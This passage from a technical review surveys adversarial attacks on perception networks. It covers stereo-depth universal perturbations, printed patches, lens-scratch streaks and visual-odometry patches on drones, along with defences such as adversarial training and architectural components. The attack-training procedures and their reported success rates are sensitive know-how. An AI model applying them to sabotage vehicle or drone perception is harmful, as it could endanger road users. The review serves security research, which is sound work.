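An operator can respond to an excessive total by scaling down all five powers until they add up to 500 mW. Tuna and colleagues point out that this would easily defeat an attack whose only goal is to exceed the limit. In 2022, Manoj and colleagues found that scaling only partly restores performance, because the power is still divided wrongly between the phones. They also tested an attack intended to reduce the data rate. With ε = 0.5, FGSM lowered the median total rate from about 50 to 45 bits per second per hertz of bandwidth. Adversarial training combined with scaling reduced this drop from about 5 to about 1.

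Adversarial training also made it harder to exceed the limit. For the large network with interference-aware aiming, the success rate of iterative attacks such as PGD at ε = 0.2 fell from up to 91% to 20–25%.

Sahay and colleagues instead trained a second network to remove perturbations from the positions before they reach the power network. This second network reduced PGD's success rate on the large network from 99% to 24%. But with interference-aware aiming, it also raised the rate of excessive totals without an attack from 9% to 21%. Both defence studies tested only per-input attacks.

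Tuna and colleagues tested a more realistic attacker, who knows and can change only part of the input. The input to their model is the signal strength between 16 radio units and four phones. The attack fills in the unknown values from sample inputs, computes a gradient for each completed input, and perturbs the input along the main direction of these gradients. When the attacker controlled half of the radio units and perturbations were limited to 8 decibels, the attack reduced energy efficiency by more than 8%, while random noise reduced it less.

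They also report that perturbations computed on a surrogate model worked almost as well as those computed on the target. In that test, however, the attacker knew the complete input, so there was nothing to fill in and every version was identical. This made the attack an ordinary per-input one, so the result is not evidence that fixed perturbations transfer.

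## Distance and motion from cameras: transfer between architectures and datasets

The power-allocation attack transferred to a network trained on the same examples as the surrogate. Berger, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Stereoscopic Universal Perturbations across Different Architectures and Datasets*, ran a harder test on networks that measure distance with two cameras. They computed a fixed perturbation on one network using recordings of real streets, then added it to computer-generated images and tested networks of other designs on the result. The average error rose to between 3.5 and 5.4 times its normal level.

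### From a shift in pixels to a distance in metres

A stereo camera takes two pictures at once from slightly different positions. The closer an object is, the further it shifts sideways between the left and right pictures. A stereo network estimates this shift, the disparity d, for every pixel. The distance z then follows from

z = f · b / d

where f is the focal length in pixels and b is the distance between the two cameras. In KITTI, a widely used collection of driving recordings, the cameras are 0.54 metres apart. Berger and colleagues shrank the images to a width of 640 pixels, which makes the focal length about 370 pixels, so z is roughly 200 / d. The table shows how an error of 3 pixels changes the estimated distance.

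| True distance | True disparity | Estimate if disparity is 3 pixels too large | Estimate if it is 3 pixels too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 20 pixels | 8.7 m | 11.8 m |
| 20 m | 10 pixels | 15.4 m | 28.6 m |
| 50 m | 4 pixels | 28.6 m | 200 m |

The same pixel error matters far more for distant objects, and underestimating the disparity causes a larger error in metres than overestimating it.

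### Training one pair of patterns

The attack uses two patterns, one for each camera. Berger and colleagues trained them on about 47,000 stereo pairs from KITTI as follows.

1. Start with both patterns at zero.
2. Add the patterns to a stereo pair and calculate how the disparity error changes with each pixel.
3. Clip these gradients to a small step size, add them to the patterns, and clip the patterns to ±ε.
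4. Go on to the next pair, and stop after one pass through the data.

Large datasets rarely include the true disparity for every image, so the team used the network's clean prediction instead. This makes the gradient zero at the start, as in the regression attacks discussed earlier, so they added a little random noise to the clean prediction. Unlike the engine and steering attacks, this search doesn't skip inputs whose predictions are already wrong enough.

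Each pattern is a 64 × 64 pixel tile, repeated 40 times to cover the image. Step 3 averages the gradient over all 40 positions, so the tile can't depend on the usual layout of a street scene. Patterns that covered the whole image without repetition did depend on that layout, and some visibly contained the outline of a road.

Training took 5.5 to 12 hours on one graphics card, depending on the network. For two of the three networks, about a fifth of the data was enough to produce an effective pattern.

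### How the error grows with ε

The main measure is the D1-error, the share of pixels whose disparity is wrong by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5% of the true value. It is a fooling rate counted over pixels instead of whole images. Berger and colleagues measured it on 40 stereo pairs from KITTI 2015 that they had not used for training. The table shows each network's D1-error under the perturbation computed for that network. Colour values run from 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.02 is about 5 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

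| ε | AANet | DeepPruner | PSMNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 1.47% | 1.28% | 4.25% |
| 0.005 | 7.62% | 8.90% | 28.97% |
| 0.02 | 48.43% | 52.74% | 87.72% |

At ε = 0.002, the attack had almost no effect.

The abstract reports a rise "from 1% to as much as 87%", but the two figures come from different networks. PSMNet rose from 4.25% to 87%, while the two networks that started near 1% reached about 50%. The 87% figure is from a white-box attack at the largest budget.

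Random noise within the same limits left the D1-error roughly constant at every ε. On average, the noise was at most half as large as the limit, but that is not nearly enough to explain the gap in error between the noise and the attack. A random tile repeated 40 times would have been a better control, since repetition alone can confuse stereo matching.

Berger and colleagues also compared their fixed patterns with the per-input FGSM attack from *Stereopagnosia* (Wong, Mundhra and Soatto, 2021). They did about as well as FGSM at small perturbation budgets and better at large ones, which mainly shows that a single FGSM step is weak here.

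The attack consistently makes the scene as a whole look closer than it is. The most common disparity estimate rose from about 2 pixels to about 50, which by the approximation above means the distance fell from 100 metres to 4, though the two values may come from different pixels. A car that relied on these estimates would be more likely to brake unnecessarily than to miss an obstacle.

Vehicles were also among the least affected objects. For AANet, the D1-error was 17% on cars and 14% on trucks, compared with 59% on vegetation and 73% on the sky. The sky figure is odd, because KITTI's true distances come from a laser scanner, which gets no reflection from the sky. The general pattern makes sense, though, because a network can match a car's edges and details between the two pictures, whereas a smooth surface looks much the same everywhere, so matches there are less certain.

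### Other networks, other images

Berger and colleagues tested transfer to another dataset on FlyingThings3D, a set of computer-generated scenes with randomly placed objects. The networks in this test were trained on Scene Flow, the larger synthetic collection that includes FlyingThings3D. The results below are for ε = 0.02 and give the D1-error for KITTI and the average disparity error in pixels for FlyingThings3D.

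| Test images | Perturbation computed on | Tested on | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI 2015 | AANet | DeepPruner | 1.28% | 52.66% |
| KITTI 2015 | AANet | PSMNet | 4.25% | 61.66% |
| FlyingThings3D | AANet | AANet | 1.30 | 9.47 |
| FlyingThings3D | DeepPruner | DeepPruner | 1.25 | 14.77 |
| FlyingThings3D | PSMNet | PSMNet | 1.27 | 18.88 |
| FlyingThings3D | AANet | DeepPruner | 1.25 | 6.60 |
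| FlyingThings3D | AANet | PSMNet | 1.27 | 6.86 |
| FlyingThings3D | DeepPruner | AANet | 1.30 | 4.49 |

On KITTI, the perturbation made for AANet harmed DeepPruner as much as DeepPruner's own did. It added about 69% as much error to PSMNet as PSMNet's own did. When both the architecture and the dataset changed, the perturbations added 32% to 40% as much error as when only the dataset changed.

This transfer is much stronger than between the steering networks that Deng and colleagues attacked, where most perturbations almost stopped working when transferred. This may be because every stereo network has to find the same point in two pictures. Berger and colleagues found that their patterns make the network's internal descriptions of matching points less alike, which would disrupt any design that compares them. But two steering networks may rely on quite different parts of the road.

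The change of dataset may be a less demanding test than it looks. Developers often train stereo networks on Scene Flow first and then adapt them to KITTI, as Berger and colleagues did with their own variants. The KITTI and Scene Flow versions of a network may therefore share much of what they learned. A network trained on neither dataset would have been a stricter test.

Tiling helped with transfer. A tiled pattern has fewer free parameters, so it has less room to overfit its training images. On FlyingThings3D, AANet's perturbation caused a D1-error of 35% on DeepPruner and 32% on PSMNet with a 64-pixel tile, compared with 23% and 25% with a pattern that covered the whole image. A 128-pixel tile was slightly better on KITTI but worse on FlyingThings3D.

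Berger and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put such a pattern on a camera lens as a filter, but they added it only to stored images. A film on a lens is far out of focus, so the camera would blur the pattern's pixel-scale detail. Berger and colleagues also point out that autonomous vehicles usually have other sensors to fall back on.

### Network components compared with adversarial training

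AANet was the most robust of the three networks and PSMNet the least, so the team looked for the components responsible and identified two.

Explicit matching compares the features of the left and right pictures directly. PSMNet only stacks these features, so later layers must learn to compare them. DeepPruner is essentially PSMNet with a matching step added.

An ordinary convolution computes each value from a fixed grid of neighbouring pixels. A deformable convolution learns which positions to sample, which may help it avoid disturbed pixels. AANet already uses both components.

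The table shows the D1-error on KITTI 2015 at ε = 0.02. Berger and colleagues computed a new perturbation for each version, so these figures measure more than resistance to transfer.

| Network | D1-error under attack |
|---|---|
| PSMNet | 87.72% |
| with 6 deformable convolutions | 66.10% |
| with 25 deformable convolutions | 52.10% |
| with 25 deformable convolutions and explicit matching | 39.47% |
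| PSMNet after adversarial training | 35.75% |
| with both components and adversarial training | 33.85% |

Removing the deformable convolutions from AANet raised its error from 48.43% to 54.32%, a much smaller difference than in PSMNet.

According to the abstract, these components reduce the effect of attacks by up to 60.5%, but a drop from 87.72% to 39.47% is a reduction of 55%. The 60.5% may come from subtracting 39.47 from 100, which gives the share of pixels still correct, not the reduction in error.

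Berger and colleagues conclude that the components rival adversarial training. That is fair for PSMNet, but less so for DeepPruner and AANet. Adversarial training reduced DeepPruner's error to 31.54%, compared with 39.47% for deformable convolutions. Combining the two in DeepPruner gave an error of 33.85%, slightly worse than adversarial training alone. Adversarial training also reduced AANet's error to 25.54%, although AANet already had both components.

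Adversarial training took 9 to 11 hours on four graphics cards, plus the time to compute the perturbations, while training each redesigned network from scratch took about four days. Adversarial training is therefore faster for a developer who already has a trained network, but the better design adds almost no time for one who has yet to train a network.

Neither defence is complete. After adversarial training, PSMNet's error under the old perturbation was 2.96%, but a new perturbation raised it to 35.75%. A test that reuses the old perturbation, as the 2026 turbofan experiment did, can therefore make a defence look much better than it is. The components also reduced the effect of ordinary blur, noise and image compression on PSMNet by about 70% on average.

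### Newer depth models

Newer stereo networks still make large errors when a suitable fixed pattern appears in the scene. Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, tested nine networks, from PSMNet to recent designs such as Monster and Mocha. Their patch covers about 9% of the image and appears the same in both camera images, as a printed poster would, whereas Berger and colleagues could alter the left and right images differently.

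Liu and colleagues first optimised the patch pixel by pixel on 200 KITTI image pairs. The patch worked on the network it was optimised on, but hardly on others. The D1-error inside the patch was below 10% for 85% to 100% of the 72 pairings of different networks, depending on which stage of the matching process they attacked.

They then searched about 44,000 simple designs, which varied in colour, texture, holes, repetition and similar features. The best patches mostly had sharp, repeated blocks and many small holes. On test images not used in the search, all 72 pairings reached at least 10%, and 60% of them exceeded 50%. The search needs only a network's output, not its gradients.

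A design with so few adjustable features has to exploit something general, like the black lines that misled simulated cars on the road. This one probably exploits a difficulty of the task itself, because repeated blocks look alike and any method can match the wrong ones.

When Liu and colleagues optimized a separate patch for each network, the D1-error was 84% for PSMNet, 75% for Monster and 90% for Mocha, so newer networks are not consistently safer. These figures count only pixels inside the patch, so they measure errors in the estimated distance to the patch, not to the rest of the scene. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers a whole object with a printed texture that blends it into the background, and reports missed obstacles and faulty path planning in tests with a complete driving system.

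One newer model, VGGT, did resist a universal perturbation. It reconstructs a scene in three dimensions from one or more pictures and estimates the camera's position. In *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how far attacks displaced the reconstructed points, using the Chamfer distance between the clean and perturbed reconstructions. With eight views of everyday objects, the distance was 0.671 for both a universal perturbation and Gaussian noise, compared with 1.958 for a 20-step per-scene attack.

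This is weak evidence that VGGT is robust to fixed perturbations in general. Song and colleagues used the 2016 method for image classifiers as their universal attack, and a method designed for three-dimensional output might work better. The noise also did considerable damage, since the distance in a separate test was only 0.02 before the attack had taken effect. If the noise was larger than the attack's budget allowed, the comparison makes the universal perturbation look weaker than it is.

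Their own attack trains a network to produce a new perturbation for each set of pictures. Producing one takes 50 to 500 milliseconds, so a fixed pattern saves little time. The attack did slightly more damage than the 20-step attack in most tests.

Models that estimate distance from a single picture have no second view to check against. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studied how a small scratch on a camera's lens or cover affects them. When a bright light such as a headlamp shines through the scratch, it causes a streak in the picture. On driving recordings, simulated streaks made vehicles appear up to 32% closer or up to 36% farther away, so a car 30 metres ahead could seem about 41 metres away. Tests with real cameras and scratched covers also produced substantial errors.

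The scratch stays the same but the streak depends on the light, so the attack is not strictly a universal perturbation, but it kept its effect in new scenes with a similar view of the target. It also avoids the focus problem of a printed filter, because the streak doesn't need pixel-level detail.

### Errors that add up along a path

Visual odometry estimates how a camera moves from one frame to the next and combines these movements into a path, so an early error affects every later position.

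How fast the error grows depends on its type. If the network overestimates every step by 5%, the position is wrong by 5% of the distance travelled. A constant turning error grows faster. If a drone flies straight ahead for 10 metres in 60 frames and the network adds a false turn of 0.1° per frame, the estimated path ends about 0.5 metres to one side. After 20 metres it is off by about 2.1 metres, so doubling the distance quadruples the error. Random errors grow more slowly because they partly cancel.

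In *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022) tested whether one fixed patch could cause such errors in TartanVO, a neural network for visual odometry. They placed a 30-metre square patch on the side of a building in a simulated city, where it filled about 22% of the picture, and simulated 100 short drone flights towards it. For every frame, they calculated how the patch would look from the drone's position. They then adjusted its colours over 100 rounds to push the estimated path as far as possible from the true one.

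The search added up the deviation over shorter stretches of each path as well as the whole. Counting only stretches from the starting point worked best on the training flights, but counting stretches from every point along the path worked best on unseen flights, probably because the patch then depended less on how a particular flight began.

The table gives the average error in the final position as a percentage of the distance travelled. The figures for a plain dark patch are derived from the published ratios.

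| Test | Distance | Plain patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated flights used for training | 10 m | 26% | 80% |
| Unseen simulated flights | 10 m | 26% | 61% |
| Simulated closed loop | 45 m | 63% | 71% |
| Unseen real flights | 1.56 m | 15% | 19% |

A patch computed separately for each training flight reached 103%, so the fixed patch added about 70% as much error. Random patches, and patches with the same colours in shuffled order, slightly reduced the error compared with the plain patch, so the pattern itself almost certainly matters.

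The patch added about a third less error on unseen flights, a drop that the test of *UniAda* could not have shown. These flights started from new positions, but all ten starting positions lay on a ring less than 18 metres wide, facing the same patch on the same building. Nemcovsky and colleagues did not test the patch in another street or on another network.

Patch size made a large difference. The error on unseen flights was 48% when the patch filled 10% of the picture, but 31% when it filled 7.5%, close to the 26% without an attack.

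In the closed-loop test, a simple navigation program used the estimated position to steer the drone towards a target. The adversarial patch increased the error by only 12% because the error was already large. Even without the patch, the drone misjudged its position by 28 metres after flying 45, which is too inaccurate for safe navigation. The attack added about 3.5 metres of error after 10 metres of unseen flight and about the same after 45 metres in the closed loop. The two tests used different flights, but their results don't suggest that the added error kept growing.

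In 2019, Boloor and colleagues tested painted lines against a simulated self-steering car. This was before Nemcovsky and colleagues ran the experiment they describe as possibly the first adversarial attack on a closed-loop control system.

The real flights used a small drone indoors. The team digitally inserted the patch into the recorded frames, where it filled about 9% of the picture. Over 1.56 metres, it increased the position error from about 23 to 30 centimetres. The effect is modest, though the smaller patch may explain part of the difference from the simulation.

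Visual odometry that doesn't use a neural network can fail too. In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori attacked a type that tracks distinctive points in the picture. Their patch, which shows content moving steadily in one direction, caused serious deviations in simulation.

A navigation system can also limit accumulated error by building a map and correcting its position when it recognises a place. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025) describes visual odometry as only one component of such systems, which aim for a path that is consistent as a whole. This correction might undo much of the drift that a patch causes, but attackers can also target it. Nemcovsky and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Ikram and others in which simple textured patches made such systems wrongly recognise places they had not visited.
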